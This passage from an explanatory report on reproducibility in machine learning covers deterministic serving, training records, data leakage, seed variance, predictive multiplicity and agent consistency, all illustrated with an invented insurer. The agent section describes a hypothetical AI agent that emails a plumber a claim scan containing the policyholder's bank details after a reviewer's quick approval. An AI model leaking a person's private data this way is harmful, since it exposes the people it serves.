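These methods also have a limited scope. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs that share a model. Suzuki found that moving a document-assessment system to a different type of GPU changed 30 of 650 verdicts with identical prompts, although two machines with the new type of GPU gave exactly the same results. Lowering a setting that controls how much text vLLM processes in one step also changed over 100 of 776 outputs when eight items ran at once, even in batch-invariant mode. An organisation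 that promises identical results has to record the GPU type and server settings, and test whether results stay identical under realistic load.

### What determinism leaves unsolved

Making a model deterministic does not make its answers more likely to be right. On the maths problems Xin and colleagues used, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.6%, about the same as the standard mode.

Small changes in the input can also change the output, even in a deterministic system. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small, older models at a temperature of 0. Repeating the same prompt gave 24% distinct outputs from gpt-4o-mini, and altering it slightly gave 57%. For llama3.1-8b, the figures were 9% and 27%. Batch invariance addresses only the variation between exact repeats. Two neighbours with the same flood damage may still get different decisions because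 one wrote "water everywhere" and the other wrote "the kitchen is flooded", though each would get the same decision every time she resubmitted her claim.

A new version of the model is a different calculation, so its answers can change even if the engineers fix the order of addition. The insurer can decide when to update a model it runs itself, but a provider may change a hosted model without notice.

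Determinism can also hide uncertainty. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making it the default because variation between answers is informative. If the reader is almost evenly split between a flood and a burst pipe, a deterministic server gives the same answer every time, and the cause looks certain. The insurer can still compare repeated answers by sampling each one with a different recorded seed on a batch-invariant server, and an auditor can then reproduce them all.

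### When identical bits are worth the price

Bitwise-identical outputs are most useful for finding out what a change did. If the insurer runs 2,500 claims through two versions of its reader on a deterministic server, every difference in output comes from the new version. The insurer can run this comparison separately from its live service, which doesn't have to be deterministic. If the comparison normally takes two hours, a threefold slowdown makes it six, which hardly matters overnight. Developers also use determinism to find bugs and to keep training stable.

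Reproducing a live decision is harder, because the server must have been deterministic when it made that decision. Turning on batch invariance in June won't recreate an answer from March, because that answer depended on a batch that nobody recorded. An insurer that wants an outside auditor to regenerate past outputs and compare them bit for bit has to pay to run the model deterministically on every claim.

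For most appeals, a stored copy of the output is enough. Suzuki objects that it can't show whether the approved system still produces that result. The objection is fair for a medical device manufacturer that has to validate its software, but Suzuki also notes that manufacturers must keep such records for at least ten years, which may be longer than the same type of GPU stays available. Any organisation with long retention periods will need the stored copies anyway.

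A tolerance is sufficient when the result is an average, such as accuracy on a large test set, or when only part of the output affects anyone. It should apply to decisions rather than wording. A rounding error changes a numerical score only slightly, but in a text it may change nothing or everything after a certain word, so a limit on how many words may differ would be almost meaningless. The insurer could require the amount and currency to match in every rerun, allow the cause of damage to differ in at most one claim in 500, and ignore the phrasing of the summary. If a rerun changes whether a claim is paid, a reviewer should look at it, since the model probably assigned similar probabilities to both outcomes.

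## Reproducing a trained model and its data

Deterministic serving lets the invented insurer rerun a claim through a model it already has. It doesn't show where the model came from or let anyone rebuild it. Engineers produce a model by running a training program on past claims, and the result depends on many choices, some of which nobody writes down.

### The training record

For each quarterly retraining, the insurer divides the closed claims into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions and a test set for measuring the final one. To rebuild the model, it needs at least the following:

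| What determines the model | What the insurer keeps |
|---|---|
| Raw data | A read-only copy of the closed claims and scans as they stood on 1 April |
| Labels | Each "payable" or "not payable", with the person who chose it, the date and the reason |
| Labelling instructions | The dated version that reviewers followed |
| Splits | A list of the claims in each of the three sets |
| Feature code | The exact version of the code that turns documents into model inputs |
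| Model code and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training) | The code version and the settings file |
| Random seeds and data order | Every seed, and the order in which the program read the claims |
| Libraries and drivers | A packaged copy of the libraries, and the driver version |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors |
| Human choices | All runs, including rejected ones, and why someone kept this one |

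The last row is easy to forget. If an engineer trains ten models that differ only in their seeds and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this on a large collection of tabular datasets and found that picking the best of ten seeds inflated AUROC by 0.045 on average, though the effect disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 rows.

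### From a refused claim to its training data

Suppose a policyholder asks in September why the insurer refused her claim for a leaking roof in May. The model gave the claim a score of 0.38, the rule escalated it to a reviewer, and the reviewer refused it. An analyst wants to know whether something in the training data explains the low score.

1. **Decision record.** The entry for the claim lists the score, the model's inputs and the model version, number 14.
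2. **Model registry.** This is a catalogue of trained models. It shows which training run produced version 14, how it did in testing and who approved it. It also holds the model file's content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, so the analyst can confirm that the file on the server is the approved one.
3. **Container.** The training run's entry points to a package that holds the program and its libraries. The analyst can start it years later with the same libraries. It doesn't include the processor or its driver, so the insurer records those separately.
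4. **Data version control.** Tools for storing code handle very large files badly. A data version control tool keeps the data elsewhere and stores a small list of hashes beside the code. Version 14's list leads to the snapshot of 1 April, even if someone has corrected the live database since.
5. **Training data.** The snapshot contains 212 refused roof claims from last year, when the labelling instructions treated a missing maintenance receipt as grounds for refusal. The insurer dropped that rule in January.

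A lineage graph connects these records by showing which item came from which. The analyst followed it backwards from the claim, and she can also follow it forwards from the 212 labels to find every model trained on them and every claim those models scored.

The hashes prove that the data haven't changed, but not that the labels were right. The graph also can't show that the old labels lowered this score. To test that, engineers could retrain the model without those labels and score the claim again. If the score rises from 0.38 to 0.45, the old labels seem to have lowered it, unless retraining on the unchanged data would also have raised it to 0.45.

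### What the insurer knew on the day

A perfect snapshot can still produce a bad model if the inputs, or features, include information from after the decision. Suppose one feature is the number of letters the policyholder has sent. If an analyst counts the letters in April for claims decided in December, the refused claims will have more, because people write to complain. The model learns that several letters mean the claim isn't payable. But hardly anyone has written yet on the day of a live decision, so this signal is rarely available when the model is used.

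The training program should therefore compute each feature from what the insurer knew on the decision date. To make this possible, the database needs to record, for every entry, both when something happened and when the insurer learned of it. If a plumber inspected a pipe on 2 March and his report arrived on 20 March, a decision on 9 March could not have used the report. The database also has to keep old values when somebody corrects them.

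Another mismatch arises when analysts write the training code and a different team writes the live code. The training code might count a household's claims over the past 365 days, while the live code counts them since 1 January. The two counts nearly agree in December, but in January the live count is almost always zero. Nothing crashes, but the scores get worse. Rerunning the training won't reveal the fault, because the test data also go through the training code.

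The best remedy is to compute features with the same code in training and in the live system. If that isn't practical, the live system can store the features it used, and a nightly job can recompute them with the training code and report any differences. The insurer could also train directly on the stored features, although a new feature would have no stored values to train on.

### Why a fixed seed may not be enough

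The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, but not the order in which numbers are added, so rounding can still vary. This is a bigger problem in training than in the forward pass alone, because training also includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. In the backward pass for attention, many processor cores contribute to the same sum, and the fastest method lets each core add its part as soon as it finishes, so the order can change from run to run.

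In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated an identical backward pass ten times. The largest deviation averaged 0.00024 for one type of attention and 0.00049 for another. With a fixed order, the deviation was zero. The differences are small, but training repeats this step many times, each time starting from the weights left by the previous step.

*Reproducibility* (2026), from the documentation of the widely used training library PyTorch, describes further causes of differences between runs. When several worker processes load data in parallel, each needs its own controlled seed. A library for image models may time several algorithms at the start and choose the fastest, so a brief slowdown can change the choice even on the same machine. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases, across platforms or between CPUs and GPUs, even with the same seeds.

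PyTorch has a deterministic mode that stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. Engineers can set it to give a warning instead, but three of the four attention methods then keep using their nondeterministic code. Someone who misses the warning may wrongly believe the run is repeatable.

Deterministic modes are also slower. Qiang and colleagues report that fixing the order of operations slows the attention part of the backward pass by up to 37.9%, because cores must wait their turn. Their scheduling method made this part up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing deterministic version, and sped up a whole block of the model by about 5% on average. They expect determinism in the other operations to add little overhead in typical large-scale training. Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce because the model generates text during training, so that step must be deterministic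 too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a project that achieved this and concludes that bit-exact reproducibility is an engineering problem that requires extra resources, rather than a fundamental limit.

Turning determinism on could add substantial training time for a company that trains a large language model for months. The insurer's scoring model might train in an hour, so the insurer has little reason to leave determinism off.

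### How much the seed matters

Deterministic training makes a run with a given seed repeatable, but a different seed still gives a different model, and neither seed is more correct. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting weights and the data order separately in a small language model, with five runs for each arrangement. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give rough estimates, but fixing only one of the two seeds seems to remove very little of the variation.

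Seeds can also noticeably change test results after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested five seeds on various standard language tasks. On the most variable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points across seeds. The paper found no support for the popular belief that 42 is an especially good seed.

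In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, the error bar people usually quote. Changing only the seed produced variation about twice as large. The project had been ranking training methods by differences too small to measure reliably.

A finding may hold despite this variation, even if the exact number changes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with five seeds and scored how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, partly because the answers were also sampled at random. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

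The insurer can train each candidate with, say, five seeds and report the range of test scores. It should choose the seed for the live model before seeing those scores. In the leaking roof example, the analyst would compare five models trained with the 212 old labels and five trained without them.

### Equally accurate, different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy and still give different answers on many individual claims. Churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model differ. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a 90% accurate model and a 91% accurate successor, whose churn could be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

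The same reasoning applies to two models that each sort claims into "payable" and "not payable" with 95% accuracy. Each is wrong on 500 of 10,000 claims. If they are wrong on the same 500, they never disagree, because there is only one wrong answer for each claim. If their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 1,000 claims, or 10%. If their errors are independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of claims.

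Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured churn on nine chemistry datasets in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They trained each model on a bootstrap, a random sample of the training data with repeats allowed. Pairs of models differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. These datasets were small, and the models were less accurate than the insurer's would need to be, so the insurer would probably see less churn. However, more data doesn't guarantee less churn, since the largest dataset, with 4,658 training examples, still had churn of 15.2%.

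Averaging the predictions of five models trained on different bootstraps reduced churn by 40% to 54% without lowering accuracy, but it took five times as much computing. Averaging five models trained on the same sample with different starting weights didn't help consistently. Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two models together and penalising differences between their predictions. With the same amount of computing as averaging two separately trained models, this reduced churn by a further 45% in the median case.

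### When the decision depends on the draw

Many different models may be about equally good at the same task. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. When these models give different answers for the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. The outcome for that person then depends on a choice that had nothing to do with them, such as the random seed.

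*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a bank's model denying an applicant a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. It cites a 2023 study by Watson-Daniels and colleagues in which such disagreement was greatest near the decision boundary and disproportionately affected people from minority groups. The stated reasons for a decision can vary too. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, points out that equally good models often differ in which features mattered.

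Not everyone considers this arbitrary. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) follows a definition by Creel and Hellman, under which a model is arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. Every model in the Rashomon set serves them about equally well, so none is arbitrary by that definition. This reasonably defends the bank's choice of model, but it doesn't explain to the rejected applicant why she was refused rather than somebody else. Multiplicity can also be useful, because an organisation can search the set for a model that discriminates less and is nearly as accurate (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026).

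There is a good argument for sending cases on which models disagree to people. Suppose the insurer let its model refuse claims as well as pay them, and had two models that were each 95% accurate and disagreed on 800 of the day's 10,000 claims. Exactly one model is wrong about each disputed claim, and because the models are equally accurate overall, each is wrong about 400 of the 800. On those claims, either model is therefore no more accurate than random guessing.

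Reviewing the 800 claims would cost €8,000 a day at €10 each and require 14 more reviewers. If the reviewers were wrong on 10% of them, errors would fall from 400 to 80, which would save €64,000 at €200 an error. Review would pay for itself unless reviewers were wrong on more than 45% of the disputed claims. They may well do worse here than usual, since claims on which two good models disagree are often hard for people too. Review would also miss the 100 claims on which both models are wrong.

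The case is weaker for the insurer's actual rule, because its model can't refuse anyone. If one model gives a claim 0.96 and another gives it 0.94, the choice of model decides only whether the policyholder is paid at once or waits for a reviewer. Finding most of the unstable cases can also take a lot of reviewing. Prastalo and Jablonka used one extra retraining to rank cases by how unstable their predictions were. The top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the flips, depending on the dataset. For the insurer, reviewing 30% of claims would mean 3,000 claims a day and 50 reviewers.

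People may not remove the arbitrariness if they just follow the score on the screen. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models with similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The two models placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

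Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). This is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so the effect could be as large as a quarter of the admission rate. The officers also read whole applications and used the score only as a rough signal, and the result is what one would expect if they had mostly ignored it. A claims reviewer with six minutes and a suggested answer might behave more like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

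### Reproducible and still wrong

An auditor could rebuild the insurer's model bit for bit and get the same 97% accuracy on the same test set, but that figure could still overstate the model's accuracy in practice. If the features included those later letters, they revealed the answers in both the training and test sets. This is data leakage, which occurs when a model is trained or tested with information it wouldn't have in real use.

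*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles evidence of leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers across 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined. The list doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it includes only fields where someone looked and found it.

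The list groups leakage into three kinds, and the insurer could commit any of them:

- **The training and test sets aren't properly separate.** The same flooded house might appear in both because the tenant and the landlord each filed a claim.
- **The model uses a feature it shouldn't have.** The count of later letters is an example.
- **The test data don't represent the cases that matter.** The insurer might test on last summer's claims and then use the model in winter.

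Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four papers in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and once the two researchers corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that results with such errors should count as irreproducible even if the original code runs perfectly. The narrower meaning used here separates whether another team gets the same number from whether the number is right.

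Some kinds of leakage matter far more than others. Roth compared flawed and correct procedures on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the data before splitting them, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed AUROC by at most 0.005, while choosing between models by their test results inflated it by 0.040. The paper is a single-author preprint. Its main experiments used tables with independent rows, so the ranking may not hold for images or for claims that arrive over time.

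Data leakage can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy on medical images. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which a model appeared 94% accurate when slices of the same patient's brain scan could fall in both the training and test sets. When all of a patient's slices stayed in one set, accuracy fell to 66%. Only 2 of the 44 studies in that review met all three of its criteria for rigour.

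Leakage also affects reviews that combine many studies. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, reanalysed a comparison of brain scans and clinical data for predicting whether depression treatment would work. At least 45% of the scan studies and 38% of the clinical ones described procedures consistent with leakage. Excluding those studies lowered the pooled odds ratio, where 1 means no predictive value, from about 12.6 to 7.5 for scans and from 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data. Scans still predicted better than clinical data, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

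Even people who are looking for leakage can miss it. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* set out to validate an earlier model and made the same kind of error that the original study appears to have made. A reviewer then noticed the new study's error. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of brain tumour images, first estimated that leakage had added less than 0.5 points to its models' accuracy. Retraining the models on properly separated data showed that the increase was 3 to 8 points.

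### What checklists can do

Reporting checklists are meant to expose such errors by making researchers describe what they did. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets, in which researchers must argue that their results are free of leakage. They say that nobody could have found the errors in the civil war papers from the text alone, but that the sheets would have revealed them. A broader checklist, REFORMS, followed in 2024. A beta version from Princeton University lets authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a study.

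In medicine, the main checklist for prediction models is TRIPOD. A 2024 version, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning and asks researchers to report whether their analysis code is available. A further guideline for the code itself is in preparation, according to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026).

Researchers often leave out much of what these checklists require. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 studies. Those with machine-learning models reported 28.4% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items, while those with conventional models reported 38.1% of the TRIPOD items. The comparison is unfair to the machine-learning studies, because all 53 studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed. The 38.1% is stronger evidence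 that researchers omit required items, since TRIPOD was already available to them.

A completed checklist can also be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their info sheets can't prevent false claims, and that checking a sheet requires an analysis that others can rerun. With the training record, an outsider can rerun the analysis and look for the letter count or the house that appears twice.

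The insurer can also test for leakage by keeping the most recent month of claims away from everyone who works on the model, then using them once to test the version it has chosen. If accuracy drops from 97% to 90%, either something leaked or the claims have changed. The test is no longer reliable if engineers adjust the model after seeing the result and then test it on the same month again.

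## Repeating and reconstructing an agent's run

In June, the policyholder with the flooded kitchen calls the invented insurer again. A plumber she has never hired has her bank details, and she wants to know how he got them. The insurer's AI agent made about 50 tool calls to arrange the repair in March. Her question is about that one run, but the insurer's managers also want to know whether the agent would do the same thing again.

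People who call an agent's work reproducible may mean that it reaches the same outcome every time, that it takes the same path, or that someone can reconstruct a past run. Any of these can be true without the others. An agent might find the right repair price every time but sometimes email a plumber before checking that the insurance policy covers the damage. An analyst with a good log can reconstruct a run even if the agent never repeats it.

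### Eight successes in a row

Most tests of agents report the share of tasks completed in a single attempt. A stricter measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p to the power of k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

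The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is almost 1 for the same agent with eight attempts. It suits a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit the insurer, which can't send eight emails and keep only the best one.

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, in success or in failure. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and 0.25 is the largest value it can take. Consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. At p = 0.9 it is 0.64.

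Two agents with the same average can differ a lot on both measures:

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on nine types of claim and always fails on a tenth | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every type | 90% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The insurer could send the tenth type of claim to reviewers and let the first agent handle the rest. No such rule would help with the second agent, because it could get any claim wrong.

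Outcome consistency can fall even as an agent improves. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. The measure is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 questions in the validation set of the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used the airline tasks from a second benchmark, τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and changes bookings or issues refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times,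 at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The amount of computing also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA.

The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but to take them in a different order. For example, the insurer's agent might open the policy, read the invoice, look up prices and email a plumber in one run, then read the invoice before opening the policy in the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the score for the mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in a sequence of four, so the score for the order is 0.5. That swap is harmless, but moving the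 email to the start also takes two edits and gets the same score, even though it could commit the insurer to a repair that the policy doesn't cover. Because the score doesn't distinguish harmless reorderings from harmful ones, an organisation that cares about the order has to specify which steps must come before which.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But on the airline tasks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying failed attempts, so it would be little use for choosing which runs a person should check. Most models handled simulated tool failures well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA.

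Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence estimates into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Some of that gap may come from how the score works. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to improve, and outcome consistency can fall as an agent gets better at hard tasks. Five runs per task is also a small sample. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because chance makes its successes and failures split unevenly.

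Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They ran each model inside only one surrounding program per benchmark, and neither program is a widely used product such as Claude Code. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in use. The latest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Suzuki included newer models in a test of commercial deployments, but repeated single prompts rather than agent runs.

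One objection is that capable enough models won't need separate reliability measures, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but argue that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. The objection is somewhat stronger than their reply suggests, because an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task already has a consistency of 0.96. But at 10,000 claims a day, that agent still fails on 100, and it matters a great deal to the insurer whether they are the same type of claim every day. You also can't tell from a high success rate what a run cost or whom the agent emailed.

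### Same tools, different arguments

When an agent calls a tool, it fills in details called arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared these arguments across 1,140 traces, each a record of the steps in one run. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, a common default. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request.

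The order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 between runs (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90). The arguments were less similar, at 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74), and only 0.52 for vague requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Fewer than 5% of the final answers were identical word for word, so a test that compares an agent's final answer with a stored one would nearly always fail.

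Runs with a stable tool order were also more often correct. Where the similarity of tool order was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Differences in arguments were not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that an organisation could treat an unstable tool order as a warning sign without knowing the right answers.

The idea is useful, but the scoring method partly produces the result, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had used every required tool. An agent that sometimes skipped one would lose points for both consistency and correctness. The scoring also accepted any argument that fitted an expected pattern. Writing "alice" for "Alice" made no difference in these tasks, but in the kitchen claim the whole problem is the difference between €17,200 and €2,300, two arguments for the same payment tool.

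Yagubyan also found that 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those steps. But even the hard tasks took about three tool calls on average, which left few later steps where runs could diverge, so the finding is weak evidence about an agent that makes 50 calls.

### Fixing the path in advance

Engineers can make an agent take the same path on every run by removing its choices. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* tested this with a harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can do. The paper used two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, and two made-up tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. The harness divided each task into four steps in a fixed order and allowed one tool per step. It checked each tool's output before moving on and limited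 retries.

A later version also controlled the plan the agent writes before it starts. The plan had to list each step and its tool in a set format, and no tool could run until the software had accepted the plan. The table gives the share of 100 runs whose trace exactly matched the most common one, followed by the change in median running time.

| Task and model | No harness | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and plan format | Time with both, against no harness |
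|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% | −14% |
| Clauses, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% | −25% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% | +47% |
| Clauses, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% | +41% |

In all four cases, runs with the complete harness used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than runs without a harness. Gemma probably became slower because it had to rewrite plans more often after the software rejected them.

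The rise from 38% to 100% mostly reflects what the log contained. Without the plan format, the agents' tool order and final outputs were already nearly identical in successful runs. Their plans differed in wording, so "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another counted as a mismatch. In the final version, the log stored the standard form of the accepted plan instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording no longer affected the measurement, even if the model still produced them.

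The tasks also left the agent little to decide. If the order of steps and the tool for each step are fixed, an ordinary program could do much of the work, and the insurer might not need an agent for it. Fixing a few steps seems more useful than fixing all of them. For example, the software could block all emails until the agent has opened the policy, but let the agent choose the order of the other steps.

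In less restricted work, a change in the plan can change what the agent investigates. Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, built a research agent on Claude Code to explain measurements of light-emitting defects in diamond and silicon carbide. When they repeated its work from the same starting document, most of the variation was in the research plan, and the calculations that followed were more consistent. The plan lists the physical models the agent will compare, so the agent may never test a model that is missing from the list. A person who wants to check such an agent at only one point should probably check the plan.

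### Two runs, 29 different studies

Two runs can have almost the same success rate and still treat many individual cases differently. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 titles and abstracts to decide which studies someone should read in full for a literature review on the social meaning of gaze. They ran the procedure twice in March 2026, with the same instructions and the same 12 files.

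| | Second run kept | Second run dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run kept | 454 | 39 | 493 |
| First run dropped | 55 | 583 | 638 |
| Total | 509 | 622 | 1,131 |

The runs agreed on 1,037 studies, or 91.7%. The first run kept 43.6% of the studies and the second kept 45.0%, so two runs choosing at random at those rates would agree on 50.6% (0.436 × 0.450 + 0.564 × 0.550). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.917 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506), or about 0.83. Two separate human screenings of the same studies agreed much less, on 72.8%, with a kappa of 0.45.

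After reading the full texts, the researchers judged 316 studies eligible. The first run had kept 261 of them and the second 262, but 29 of the eligible studies had been kept in one run and excluded in the other. Comparing only the totals would hide this difference. If the records were insurance claims, 29 policyholders would have had different results on different days.

A second run of the same model is also a weak check on the first. Keeping every study that either run kept would have recovered 276 of the 316 eligible studies. Doing the same with the two human screenings would have recovered 310, although people would then have had to read 647 full texts instead of 548. The two model runs shared most of their mistakes. Both missed the same 40 studies, whereas independent misses would have overlapped on about nine.

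Figalová and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these counts. They obtained full texts only for studies kept by at least one of four screenings, including the first GPT-5.4 run, so the counts may omit eligible studies that all four missed. One person also made all the final judgements. Neither point affects the agreement figures.

### What the log must contain

None of these measurements would help the policyholder, because they describe what an agent tends to do. To find out what it did in March, the insurer needs an event log, a list of everything that happened in the run, in order, to which the software can add entries but whose existing entries nobody can edit. For the kitchen claim, it would work like this:

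1. **Record the starting conditions.** These are the claim file as it stood, the exact model version, the full instructions, the settings, and the tools the agent could use with their permissions.
2. **Store every exchange with the model.** The log needs the complete text sent to the model at each step, including anything the surrounding software added, and the complete reply.
3. **Store every tool response.** If the agent looked up the price of a kitchen floor in March, the same website may show another price in June. A web address alone would not explain the agent's estimate.
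4. **Write down actions before and after they happen.** The software records that it is about to send an email, sends it, and then records the mail server's confirmation. If it crashes in between, the unfinished entry tells the engineers to check with the mail server before anyone tries again.
5. **Record approvals with what the approver saw.** The entry holds the permission prompt as it appeared on the screen, the reviewer's answer and how long she took.

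The recorded starting conditions should include details that look trivial. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 records in one file, it kept 66.8% of the eligible studies, compared with 82.6% in the first run with 12 files. A log that included the model's name and the screening criteria, but not how the records were divided, would omit a possible cause of much of the difference.

The insurer can answer the policyholder's question from the log in a few minutes. The agent attached a scan called "claim_form.pdf" to its email, and the last page of the scan contained her bank details. The reviewer approved the email after nine seconds. The approval screen displayed the recipient, the text and the name of the attachment, but not its contents. If the log had recorded only "approved by reviewer", the reviewer would have seemed careless. The fuller record suggests that the problem was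 the design of the approval prompt, which the insurer can fix for every reviewer at once.

Such a log also contains the bank details, and probably much else that the insurer would not want a second plumber to read. The insurer has to restrict access to the log and decide how long to keep it.

### Replaying a record and rerunning the model

Replay means stepping through the log using the stored model replies and tool responses, without calling the model or any tool. A rerun calls the model again. The two provide different evidence, but people easily confuse them because both can appear on a screen as the agent working through the claim.

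| | Model's replies | Tool responses | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | From the log | From the log | What the agent did in March |
| Rerun on stored responses | New | From the log, where they fit | Whether the model tends to do it again |
| Fresh run | New | Live or simulated | What the whole system would do today |

A replay is useful for testing the software around the model. The engineers could add a rule that blocks attachments containing account numbers, replay the March run, and see whether the rule stops the email. A replay can't be used to measure the agent's consistency, because it always gives the same result if the log is complete.

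To learn whether the agent would attach the form again, they have to rerun it more than once. If the fault occurs in 10% of runs, a single rerun has a 90% chance of missing it, and even 20 reruns have about a 12% chance of missing it every time. The reruns must use a stand-in email tool that returns "sent" without sending anything, or the plumber could receive her bank details again.

Stored responses only cover the requests the agent made in the original run. In March the agent searched for "kitchen floor repair price", but in a rerun it may search for "replace flooded kitchen floor", which has no stored response. Given how much arguments varied in Yagubyan's tests, this will happen often. The engineers can stop the rerun there and note where it diverged, or let a simulator answer. They shouldn't return the stored response to a different request, because the agent would then be reacting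 to a situation that never existed.

### Reusing the steps that haven't changed

A rerun can also replace work that was fine. Suppose the reviewer corrects the invoice amount and asks the agent to update its report on the claim. An agent that works in one long conversation may rewrite the whole report, including a section on the policy that a colleague has already checked.

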